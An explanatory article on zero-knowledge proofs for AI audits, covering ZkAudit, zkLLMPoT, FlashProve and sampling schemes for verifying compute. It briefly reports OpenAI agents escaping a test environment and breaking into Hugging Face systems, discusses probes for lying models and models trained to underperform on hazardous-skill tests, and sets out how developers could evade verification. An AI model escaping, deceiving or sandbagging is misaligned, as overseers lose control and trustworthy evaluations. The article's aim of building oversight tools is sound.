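# Zero-knowledge proofs for AI audits and the verification of training compute

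## What is a zero-knowledge proof, and how can a short proof vouch for a long computation?

A zero-knowledge proof is a protocol in which one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers have studied such proofs since 1985, and blockchain developers were among the first to use them widely. More recently, researchers have proposed using them to help oversee AI. An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so a developer has good reason not to hand them over. An auditor, a regulator or a foreign government may still want evidence that, for example, the model got the safety score the developer reports, or that it is the model the public is now using. Letting the auditor query the model over the internet doesn't settle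 this, because the developer controls which model answers. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer would keep the weights, and the auditor would have a proof to check rather than only the developer's word.

### Proofs as conversations

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, started from the observation that a proof usually reveals more than the fact it establishes. For example, the obvious way to prove that a network has a route through every point exactly once is to show the route, but then the verifier learns the route itself as well as the fact that one exists. Likewise, the obvious way to prove something about a model's weights is to reveal the weights.

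Their alternative was a proof like one given in a lecture, where the audience can interrupt with questions. The verifier asks randomly chosen questions, the prover answers, and the verifier tolerates a very small chance of error. Such a conversation is a proof system if it has two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true statement with overwhelming probability. Soundness means that no prover, however it behaves, can convince the verifier of a false statement except with negligible probability. In the 1985 definition, "negligible" means smaller than 1/nᵏ for every fixed k, once the length n of the statement is large enough. The verifier only has to trust its own coin tosses, and doesn't need to trust the prover or know what program the prover runs.

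The third property, zero knowledge, is harder to define, because it requires saying what it means to learn nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues gave the example of a reporter who telephones a police officer. If the reporter could write out the conversations at home, each with the same probability as in a real call, the reporter would learn nothing by calling. The formal definition uses a simulator, an efficient program that receives the statement but no help from the prover, and produces transcripts that no efficient test can tell from real ones. If a simulator exists, the verifier could have produced alone whatever it sees in the conversation.

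A simulator must exist for every efficient verifier, including one that breaks the rules to extract secrets, as an auditor trying to steal model weights would. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), the journal version of the same work, describes a simple protocol in which the verifier sends numbers it has built itself and the prover reports which of them are squares in a certain kind of arithmetic. An honest verifier already knows the answers and learns nothing, but a dishonest one could send the number 42 instead and get an answer that nobody knows how to compute efficiently. Because the simple protocol may leak information in this way, the paper replaces it with a longer one.

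### Proving knowledge of a square root

The journal version also contains a protocol short enough to follow by hand. All its arithmetic is modulo a large number N, which means keeping only the remainder after division by N. Everyone knows N and another number x. The prover knows a secret w with w² = x mod N. If N is the product of two large primes that the verifier doesn't know, finding such a w is as hard as factoring N. Each round goes as follows.

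1. The prover picks a random r and sends u = r² mod N.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks for either r or rw.
3. The prover sends the number requested, and the verifier squares it. The square of r must equal u, and the square of rw must equal ux.

As a toy example, let N = 77 and w = 10, so x = 100 mod 77 = 23. The prover picks r = 6 and sends r² = 36. If the verifier asks for r, it receives 6 and checks that 6² = 36. If it asks for rw, it receives 60 and checks that 60² = 3600 and 36 × 23 = 828 leave the same remainder when divided by 77, which they do (58).

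Someone who doesn't know w can prepare for either question but not both. They can prepare for the first by picking r and sending u = r², as an honest prover would. Preparing for the second means picking any number z, sending u = z²/x, and answering with z, which passes because z² = ux. A cheat who could answer both questions about the same u would have both r and rw, and could divide rw by r to get w. So each round catches a cheat with probability 1/2, and the chance of passing 20 rounds is 1 in 1,048,576 (2²⁰).

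Like a cheating prover, the simulator guesses the question first and builds u to fit. If the verifier's program then asks the other question, the simulator rewinds it and tries again, so it needs two attempts on average. The finished transcripts have exactly the same distribution as real ones, even though the simulator doesn't have w. Anyone can therefore forge a transcript, but a live proof still convinces the verifier because it knows that it chose its question after u arrived. A third party can't confirm that order from the transcript.

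Proving that a root exists is different from proving that the prover knows one, and this difference matters for AI. Matching weights may exist for almost any published fingerprint, so an auditor wants proof that the developer has them. The argument about dividing rw by r is the standard way to show that a protocol proves this stronger claim.

Zero-knowledge proofs exist for much more than square roots. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that, if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP contains the statements for which some piece of evidence, once found, is easy to check. "I know weights that match this fingerprint and answer at least 900 of these 1,000 questions correctly" is such a statement, with the weights as the evidence. So in principle the auditor's problem has had a solution since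 the 1980s. But the exchange between prover and auditor grows with the length of the computation, and a single answer from a large model can take trillions of operations.

### From a conversation to a short proof

The modern answer is a succinct proof, a single message that takes much less work to check than the computation takes to run. There are many designs, but most share a few steps.

The first is to fix the hidden data with a commitment, a short published value that the prover can't later reconcile with different data. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns any input into a short string (typically 32 bytes) so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. In a Merkle tree, the prover hashes every entry of its data, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one value remains. This value, called the root, is the commitment. To reveal a single entry later,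 the prover sends it with the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path to the root. For a billion entries, the prover sends 30 hashes, which take up just under a kilobyte. To hide the other entries, the prover also mixes a random string into each one before hashing. Without these strings the tree could leak badly, because a weight stored in 16 bits has only 65,536 possible values, and anyone could hash them all and compare.

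Next, the prover writes the computation as equations. Each intermediate result gets its own variable, so y = (a + b) × c becomes s = a + b and y = s × c. To show that the program ran correctly, the prover must then show that it holds values that satisfy every equation and match the commitment. The arithmetic is done in a finite field, usually the whole numbers modulo a large prime p, where addition, subtraction, multiplication and division need no rounding.

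A long computation gives billions of equations, and checking each one would save no work. A proof can avoid this by encoding the data as a polynomial, because two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. For example, the lists (3, 1, 4) and (3, 1, 5) become the polynomials 3 + x + 4x² and 3 + x + 5x² modulo 11. The lists differ in only one of three places, but the polynomials differ at ten of the eleven points, all except x = 0. A check at one random point will therefore probably detect even a single error. For a list of a billion entries and a prime modulus near 2¹²⁸, the chance of missing an error is below 1 in 2⁹⁷.

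The sumcheck protocol uses this fact to let a verifier confirm the sum of a polynomial g over all combinations of zeros and ones without adding up all 2ᵛ terms, where v is the number of variables in g. One can reduce a list of equations to one such sum by multiplying the error in each equation by a random coefficient and claiming that the total is zero. The protocol removes one variable per round. For example, if g(x, y) = 3xy + x + 2 modulo 101, the four terms are 2, 2, 3 and 6, and the prover claims that they sum to 13.

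- The prover sends what remains after summing over y only, which is 5x + 4. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 13 (4 + 9), and picks a random point, say x = 7, where the line has the value 39.
- The prover sends g(7, y) = 21y + 9. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 39 (9 + 30), and picks another random point, say y = 4, where the value is 93.
- The verifier computes g(7, 4) for itself and gets 84 + 7 + 2 = 93.

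A prover who claimed 14 would have to send a false line in the first round. That line could meet the true one in at most one of the 101 possible points, so the verifier's random choice would almost certainly leave the prover with another false claim to defend. This would repeat each round until the last step, when the verifier checks the remaining claim against a single value of g. In a real system, g encodes the hidden data, so the verifier can't compute that value. The prover supplies it instead, along with a short proof that it agrees with the commitment.

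Applying sumcheck directly to an arbitrary computation can require an infeasible amount of work from the prover. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Wang, 2025) explains how the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, avoids this by running sumcheck inside a larger protocol that keeps the work manageable for both the prover and the verifier. *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving* (Dao, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) describes sumcheck as foundational to modern proof systems and focuses on making it faster because the prover's work has become a bottleneck.

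Finally, the Fiat–Shamir transformation removes the need for a conversation by replacing each of the verifier's random choices with a hash of the statement and everything the prover has sent so far. The prover can't predict the hash before fixing its message, so this preserves the order of events that made the live conversation convincing. The prover can now work alone and publish one file that anybody can check, which suits an audit with several interested parties.

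Replacing the live verifier with a hash function makes cheating easier. A cheating prover can privately try different first messages until one happens to produce easy questions, whereas a live verifier allows only one attempt at a time and each failure risks exposure. Cheating in the 20-round square-root protocol would take about a million tries, which a laptop can do quickly, so designers aim for attacks to need at least 2¹⁰⁰ or 2¹²⁸ steps. Soundness is also a weaker guarantee than it was in 1985, because it now holds only against provers with limited computing power. Cryptographers call proofs with this weaker guarantee "arguments".

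### SNARKs, STARKs and zkVMs

A SNARK is a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, and a zkSNARK is one that also hides the prover's data. The smallest proofs use elliptic-curve cryptography. One widely used scheme, published by Jens Groth in 2016, produces proofs that consist of three curve elements and take up roughly 200 bytes. It needs a trusted setup, in which somebody generates public parameters from secret random numbers and then destroys those numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs of false statements. Groth's scheme needs a new setup for each computation, while some later schemes use one setup for many computations. A large quantum computer would break all of these elliptic-curve schemes.

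STARKs (the T stands for "transparent") don't need a secret setup. They rely on hash functions, which should also withstand quantum computers, but their proofs are larger, commonly a hundred kilobytes or more. For an audit, even a megabyte is tiny compared with the weights of a large model. Governments that distrust each other might value not having to agree on who runs the setup far more than the saved space. The labels SNARK and STARK also overlap, since a non-interactive STARK is a SNARK by the general definition. Engineers often wrap a large STARK inside a small elliptic-curve proof to shorten the final file, but this brings back the setup and the exposure to quantum attack.

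A zkVM is a layer on top of such proof systems. A programmer writes an ordinary program and compiles it for a simple processor, and the zkVM proves that the processor executed every instruction correctly. It inherits its setup, proof size and assumptions from the underlying proof system. The programmer no longer has to write equations by hand, but the prover must account for every processor step, which adds work. With all of these tools, proving a computation takes far more computation than running it.

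### Checking a matrix product

Neural networks are better suited to random checks than most software, because nearly all their arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and a matrix product is much easier to check than to compute. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to do this in 1977. Suppose the prover claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The verifier picks a random vector r and checks whether Cr equals A(Br), which only requires multiplying matrices by vectors.

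The product of A = [[1,2],[3,4]] and B = [[5,6],[7,8]] is [[19,22],[43,50]]. If the prover claims that it is C = [[19,22],[43,51]], the verifier can check the claim with the vector r = (2,3). The verifier computes Br = (28,38), then A(Br) = (104,236) and Cr = (104,239). The second entries differ, so the verifier rejects the claim.

The gap of 3 is the error of 1 multiplied by the second entry of r. Modulo a prime p, the test misses this error only if that entry is 0, which has probability 1/p. The probability is no higher for any other wrong matrix. Multiplying two n × n matrices the standard way takes about n³ multiplications, while the check takes about 3n². When n is 4,096, that is about 69 billion multiplications compared with 50 million.

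The prover must commit to its matrices before it learns the random vector r. If it had known that the verifier would use (2,3), it could have claimed [[19,22],[46,48]], in which both entries of the second row are wrong. The verifier would have accepted this, because the errors cancel for that vector (46 × 2 + 48 × 3 = 236). After the commitment, the vector can come either from the verifier or from a Fiat–Shamir hash of the commitment.

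Freivalds' test alone hides nothing, because the verifier needs A, B and C to run it, and in a neural network one of those matrices holds the weights. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a short proof may also leak information about the data behind it, and that many blockchain systems with "zk" in their name use such proofs only because they are short, for transactions that are public anyway. A short, sound proof used in an audit could therefore reveal something about the weights unless its designers also made it zero-knowledge.

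Proof systems add zero knowledge with commitments and masking. The prover commits to the matrices and carries out the comparison inside the proof, so the verifier sees only a commitment and a few values at random points. Those values depend on the weights, so the prover first blends random numbers into whatever it will reveal. The square-root protocol used the same method. The verifier sees rw, but because r is random, rw looks like a random number and reveals nothing about w. In current systems, this layer can add little work, since almost all of the work goes into proving the computation itself. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes VEIL, a tool from the company Succinct that adds zero knowledge to one family of hash-based proof systems for about 3% more proving work.

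## How can a developer prove an audit result without showing the weights?

Auditors want to look inside AI models, and developers are reluctant to let them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes what happened after AI agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. But developers do have secrets to protect. The paper notes that outsiders with only ordinary query access can extract training data from a model or train an imitation of it.

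From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Similar laws in California and New York have no such requirement (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois law gives the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" and protects trade secrets by conventional means, such as confidentiality rules, on-site review and limits on note-taking, rather than requiring cryptographic proofs.

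### ZkAudit: prove the training, then answer questions

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, published an early full design called ZkAudit. It works as follows.

1. The developer publishes a commitment to every example in its training dataset.
2. Public random bits, which the developer can't choose, fix the order in which training will use the examples.
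3. The developer trains the model by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. For each batch, it proves that it calculated the adjustment correctly.
4. The developer publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. An auditor sends a function F of the data and weights. The developer computes F privately and publishes the answer, with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

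The order is random because a trainer who controls it can plant hidden behaviour in the model. The training proof is needed for questions about data. Without it, a developer accused of using copyrighted photographs could commit to a dataset unrelated to the model and truthfully prove that it contained none of the photographs.

The proofs reveal only the output of F, but that output can reveal a lot. For example, an auditor could ask for a function that prints the training data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect the two sides to agree on what to test, and accept that a developer may refuse to answer. The developer therefore still has a say in what is tested, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face investigation, even though ZkAudit makes the results trustworthy.

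Training was hard to fit into a proof because proof systems work with whole numbers, while training relies on many small fractional adjustments. ZkAudit multiplies each number by a scale factor of up to 32,768 (2¹⁵) and rounds the result. Earlier systems rounded down after every division, which loses too much precision, so ZkAudit rounds to the nearest whole number. To prove that b is a/c rounded this way, the prover shows that 2a + c = 2cb + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c. For 19/10, this gives 48 = 20 × 2 + 8, so b is 2, whereas rounding down would give 1. Rounding to the nearest whole number raised the accuracy of three models on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, by 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points.

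Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried ZkAudit on MobileNet v2, an image classifier with a few million parameters, and on a small film recommender. Compared with ordinary training, MobileNet v2 lost 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on pictures of skin diseases, flowers and cars. The recommender did as well as with ordinary training.

The paper's cheapest audit tested for censorship, where a platform shows an item less prominently than its own recommender would. The developer proves the recommender's scores for a random sample of items, and the auditor uses these to estimate where the item should rank. With 600 samples, the estimate has at least a 90% chance of being within 5 percentage points of the true position, and the proofs cost $0.42. Getting within 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59.

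For the copyright audit, the developer extracts numerical features from each training image and proves that no image's features are too close to those of the copyright holder's image. This audit cost $108 for a dataset of 1,020 flower pictures. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, examined how the recommender would have behaved if the developer had trained it on different inputs or with different settings. The developer has to prove two training runs for this audit.

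Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated these costs from computing time and the price of a rented server. They compared the $8,456 with the average of $13 million that a large US company pays for a financial audit, but such a company's AI models would be far larger than their recommender. At the copyright audit's rate of about ten cents an image, checking a billion images would cost around $100 million.

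### zkLLMPoT: commit first, then see the test

The main obstacle to using ZkAudit on large language models is the time it takes to prove training. A single training step on one image took up to 328 seconds to prove, and a language model needs many steps, each much larger.

A developer can prove a model's score without proving how the model was trained. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes a system by South and colleagues that proves how a model with hidden weights performed on a public benchmark. But a developer can train on the benchmark's questions, commit to the resulting weights, and then produce a valid proof of an excellent score.

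*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that proves how a finished model scores on an auditor's text without showing the weights. The auditor picks the text after the developer has committed to the weights. Although "PoT" stands for "proof of training", the system doesn't prove anything about how the developer trained the model.

1. The auditor fixes the objective (the formula for the score) and the range of scores that will count as a pass. The developer turns the objective and the model's architecture into equations.
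2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test sequences, which are pieces of text, and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the committed model on the sequences and sends the score, along with commitments to the intermediate results of each layer.
5. The developer proves the calculation one layer at a time, working backwards from the score. Each sumcheck turns a claim about a layer's output into one claim about its weights and another about its input, which is the output of the layer before.
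6. The auditor checks that the claims link up, that they agree with the commitments and the test text, and that the score is in the agreed range.

As in Freivalds' test, the developer has to commit to the weights before it sees the questions. If it then tuned the model to answer them, the new weights wouldn't match the commitment. The developer can still train on the general subject of the test beforehand, but the model then has to do well on questions the developer hasn't seen. The auditor needs new questions for every new set of weights, because the developer can train its next model on the old ones.

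Only the last part of the calculation depends on the objective, so the same protocol can serve several kinds of test. The default objective is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token (a word or part of a word), one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. If the probabilities for three tokens are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss is ln 2 + ln 4 + ln 8, or about 4.16. Liang and colleagues adapt it in three ways:

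- For a fairness gap, the developer proves the difference between the losses on two sets of text, for instance about two groups of people.
- For memorisation, it proves the loss on a single passage. An unusually low loss suggests that the model saw the passage in training.
- For refusals, it proves the loss on examples in which the right response to a harmful request is to decline. A low loss means that the model finds the refusal likely, though this doesn't prove that it would refuse when writing its own answer.

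Liang and colleagues report proving times for a single sequence of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, on one Nvidia A100 GPU. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking a proof took under half a second. Committing to the weights of the smaller models took another 138 to 206 seconds, but the developer needs to do this only once per model. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of sequences, a test with 1,000 of them would take 11 to 16 hours for the smaller models and about 36 hours for the largest.

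Liang and colleagues calculated their reported audit times by timing the main operations separately, using made-up numbers in arrays of the right size, and adding up the results. These operations are the matrix products, normalisation, activation functions and softmax (which turns scores into proportions). The breakdown has no entry for looking up the input tokens, encoding their positions or calculating the final loss. There is also no separate time for the new commitments to the model's intermediate results that each audit needs. Liang and colleagues write that their prototype can join the operations into one circuit and add the masking needed for zero knowledge, but they don't report a full run with a real model and real text.

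The certified score also belongs to a copy of the model with rounded weights. Liang and colleagues argue that the rounding is too fine to matter, because the differences an audit looks for are much larger. In earlier work, for example, further training on biomedical text reduced a model's average loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. The argument is reasonable, but they don't measure how much the rounding changes a real model's score.

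### What a correct score leaves open

Even a complete version of zkLLMPoT would only show that the committed weights get a certain score on certain text. Liang and colleagues warn against reading a proof as a broader guarantee of a model's safety, origin or fitness for a particular use. Checking that users later get the same model would take further proofs.

A correct score can come from a test that doesn't measure the risk. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to detect when a language model is lying, partly by reading its internal activations. The training examples came from models instructed to deceive. On new examples of this kind, the probes scored 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On other kinds of lies, such as denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful purpose, they averaged 0.67, and some did no better than guessing.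 A developer could correctly prove the 0.99 score, but the auditor would still have a poor lie detector.

In the same experiments, probes given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored slightly higher on average (0.92) than probes given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.90). This suggests a good use for proofs. With a system like ZkAudit, a developer could run a probe on the hidden layers and prove the result without showing those layers to the auditor, although somebody would first have to train the probe on the model's activations.

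Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. A model that does well on a test of hacking skills has those skills, but if it does badly, the questions may have been poorly worded, and better prompting might bring out more ability. The developer could also have trained the model to do badly on the whole subject, even without knowing the exact questions. Committing to the weights doesn't prevent this, because the poor performance is built into them.

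Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, explain that evaluators who want to find the upper limit of a model's abilities need a version without safeguards. zkLLMPoT can compare two committed models, so a developer could prove scores for versions with and without safeguards. But the proof wouldn't show that the second version had no safeguards. Neither Waiwitlikhit and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues offer a solution.

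The training data raise a similar problem. ZkAudit proves that the weights came from the committed dataset, but the developer chooses what goes into that dataset. The developer could alter copyrighted images enough to get past the similarity check, then commit to and train on the altered versions. If training starts from a public pre-trained model, the proof doesn't cover that model's data either. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit doesn't protect against malicious changes to the data, and that auditors need separate evidence that the data are genuine and correctly prepared. They suggest adding verifiable database queries and zkVMs. Balan and colleagues found that existing systems rarely cover the steps between raw data and training data. In zkLLMPoT, the developer doesn't commit to any training data, so the memorisation test gives only an indirect hint of what the model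 learned from.

Both systems also reveal the model's architecture, including the number, size and type of its layers, because the equations in the proof describe it. Developers often keep the architecture secret, since a better one gets more performance out of the same computing power. Balan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could check the proofs in private and issue certificates. That would hide the architecture from competitors, but everyone else would have to trust the regulator about the result.

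Auditors also have secrets to protect, since a test of hacking or weapons knowledge may contain dangerous material. Bucknall and colleagues object that ZkAudit lets the developer see the whole audit. So does zkLLMPoT, in which the developer learns the objective before committing to the weights and receives the questions afterwards. Bucknall and colleagues recall that Volkswagen programmed cars to recognise the official emissions test and behave differently during it, which would have been harder if the company had known less about the test conditions. They suggest using a neutral intermediary or secure hardware that hides each side's secrets from the other. In one early trial of secure hardware, however, the evaluators could still see the model's architecture.

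Much of an audit isn't calculation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should not only test individual models but also examine a company's security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. This involves reading governance records and interviewing staff. The Illinois audits will also go beyond testing models, since the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and whether it complies with its own published safety framework.

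## What does it cost to prove which model answered, and can the proof software be trusted?

An audit is of little use if the developer then serves a different model. A provider can cut costs by quietly running a smaller model, as Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT*, and so can a routing service that sits between the user and the developer. A provider could also run a more expensive model to inflate performance results, as Сизов (2026) mentions in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*. Or it might pass off a strong model as a weak one to escape regulation, a possibility 杨 (2026) raises in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*.

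Users currently have little evidence of which model answered them. The quality of an answer is a poor guide. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that contracts typically don't tie the model on the bill to the weights that ran. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes logs as the level of proof available in production today, but logging is off by default on Amazon's Bedrock service.

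A proof of inference (running a trained model to produce outputs) would fill this gap. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, and the auditor tests the model behind that commitment. Each later answer comes with a proof that the same weights produced it, so a user can check that the commitment in the proof matches the audited one. The proof would also have to account for any hidden instructions the provider adds to the user's prompt, since these can change the model's behavior.

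### Where the cost comes from

Random checks like Freivalds' make matrix multiplication relatively cheap to prove, so much of the overhead comes from everything around it.

The prover needs to commit to the weights only once, but it must commit to many new intermediate results for every request. These commitments use a lot of memory. A weight that takes one byte in the ordinary model becomes a number in a finite field, which may take four bytes or more. Hash-based systems then add redundancy, typically at least doubling the data, before they hash it. The GPU therefore spends much of its time encoding, hashing and moving data that ordinary inference would use once and discard.

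Non-linear functions are awkward for a different reason: they can rely on operations that a finite field doesn't have, such as the exponential eˣ in softmax. The prover usually works from a table of inputs and outputs instead, and proves that every pair it used is in the table. Since e³·⁷ is e³ × e⁰·⁷, the prover can split an input into parts, look them up separately and multiply the results. For a 16-bit input, this replaces a table of 65,536 entries with two tables of 256.

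One common way to prove the lookups uses fractions. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 5, and the prover's hidden list is 2, 2, 5. The prover states that it used the three table entries zero times, twice and once. If this is true, then for any X that doesn't make a denominator zero,

1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 5) = 0/(X − 1) + 2/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 5).

The verifier tests the equation at a random X. If the hidden list contained a 3, the left side would include 1/(X − 3) with no matching term on the right, so the two sides would differ at almost every X. For a table of input-output pairs, the prover first uses a random coefficient to combine each pair into one number.

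A language model needs many lookups. Its attention layers score each token against itself and every earlier token, so a text of 1,024 tokens produces about 525,000 scores in each attention head, and each layer has many heads. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system that also covers normalisation, activation functions and selecting the k largest values in a list. The system proves small pieces of the computation separately, then merges the proofs into one. The final proof takes the same time to check however large the model is, but the prover still has to prove every piece.

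In 2024, an important early system called zkLLM took about 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, according to dcolley. A GPU normally makes such a pass in about a second. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois said that several groups had been closing this gap over the previous two years, and that real-time proofs for frontier models looked increasingly plausible.

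### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that the company open-sourced in November. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the proof company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with downloadable weights. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for any one token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks.

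FlashProve is a hash-based zkSNARK and works in four steps.

1. The provider commits to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes on one H100 GPU and covers roughly 16 million requests. Users download 6.5 MB of data for the commitment.
2. The model answers a request in the usual way.
3. The prover takes the finished text and proves that the committed weights produced the reply.
4. The user checks the proof on an ordinary processor, without seeing the weights.

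The prover saves a lot of work by waiting until the reply is finished. A model has to generate its tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before, but the prover can process the finished tokens together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists two other important choices. The prover's work grows with the 17 billion active parameters rather than all 400 billion, and the weights pass through the GPU in segments. The compressed weights take up 232 GB, far more than the 80 GB on an H100, so the computer keeps them in main memory and needs about 290 GB of it.

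The prover handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 when it works on 24 requests at a time. At that rate, a request of 1,024 tokens uses about nine seconds of GPU time, though the whole batch takes nearly four minutes. A request of that length on its own takes about a minute, at 17 tokens per second. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

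Each proof takes up 18.78 MB, for a text of a few kilobytes, so a provider that kept a million of them would need about 19 terabytes. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on a single thread, while the model needs only about an eighth of a second of GPU time to process the text. However, the user can check the proof without a GPU or the model's weights.

The overhead of FlashProve, Anthropic's open-source prototype for provable inference, is about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, or about 94 times at the heaviest load tested (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). To prove every answer, a provider would need 70 to 95 extra GPUs for each one that serves users. Proving one answer in a thousand would add 7 to 9% to the provider's GPU time. The comparison isn't exact, because FlashProve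 used 4-bit weights, while the ordinary inference ran on eight H100s with 8-bit weights.

FlashProve can handle only 1,024 tokens of context per request, or about 750 English words, whereas an AI agent working on a large program may need to read hundreds of pages. A context of 100,000 tokens has nearly 10,000 times as many attention scores as one of 1,024. Ordinary inference has to calculate those scores too, but they are among the more computationally demanding things to prove, so the overhead relative to ordinary inference could well be higher for long texts.

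Such a proof also needs a fixed rule for choosing tokens. A language model gives a probability for each possible next token, and providers usually pick one at random. A provider that could choose freely among the plausible tokens could steer the answer while still using the right model. Always taking the most probable token prevents this, as does fixing the random numbers in advance. The served model must also round its numbers the same way as the proof, since a tiny difference can change which token is chosen.

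Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress", and Сизов reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy FlashProve.

Weaker checks need less computation. Some chips can attest to the software they are running, but noze notes that NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats its H100 is meant to resist. This matters if the suspected cheat owns the data centre. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes how to catch a dishonest provider using systems that already split a computation between several machines to keep the user's data private. The method relies on that privacy to detect cheating. One version was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on a single pass through Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. It resists many kinds of attack but doesn't give the same guarantee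 as a proof.

### Checking a random sample

A provider may only have to prove which model produced a random sample of its answers, chosen by the verifier. In the summer of 2026, people working on the verification of AI compute debated how far this could reduce the cost of what *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) calls inference-only verification, which aims to establish that monitored chips only run permitted models. A cheat might use the chips for secret training and disguise the data passed between machines as ordinary answers. A "false token" is one that the declared model didn't produce.

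If the developer uses a share b of its computing power for proofs, and a proof takes h times as much computing power as the original computation, it can prove a fraction p = b/h of its tokens. Each false token goes undetected with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all m false tokens go undetected is (1 − p)ᵐ, or about e^(−pm) when p is small.

If b is 0.1% and h is a million, roughly the overhead that one of the participants measured on very small models, then p is one in a billion. The chance of escape falls to 1% when pm reaches 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100), which takes 4.6 billion false tokens. At about two bytes per token, the cheat could pass around 9 GB before facing a 99% chance of detection. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter. On these numbers, even an overhead of a million looks acceptable.

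The objection was that this leaves out the context. When a model writes a token, it reuses stored results from all the tokens before it, and a proof about the new token must cover those results too. With an average context of 10,000 tokens, this multiplies the proving work by about 10,000. The developer can then prove only one token in 10¹³, and the cheat can pass 46 trillion false tokens, or about 92,000 GB.

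Choosing whole requests instead of single tokens spreads the computation for the context over the entire reply. This helps if false tokens are scattered across many requests, but a cheater can pack them into as few requests as possible. If nearly every token in those requests is false, the total is again about 46 trillion.

FlashProve changes the result considerably because it proves whole requests, which means its overhead already includes the context. With the overhead rounded up to 100 and b still at 0.1%, the developer could prove one request in 100,000, and the chance of escape would fall to 1% after about 460,000 false requests. Even if every one contained 1,024 false tokens, they would total about 470 million tokens, or just under 1 GB. If FlashProve could handle 10,000-token contexts at the same overhead, the limit would be 4.6 billion tokens, as in the original calculation.

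All of these figures assume that the developer can't predict which requests the verifier will pick. The developer therefore has to commit to a record of its traffic before the verifier chooses, and keep the prompts and replies so that it can prove them later. The record must also be complete, because a cheating developer would otherwise leave out the false tokens. Proofs can't establish completeness by themselves, and Lui mentions the need for separate measures to account for undeclared computation. A developer that fails to produce a requested proof has to be treated as if it had cheated. Otherwise, it could blame a technical fault whenever the verifier picked a request with false tokens.

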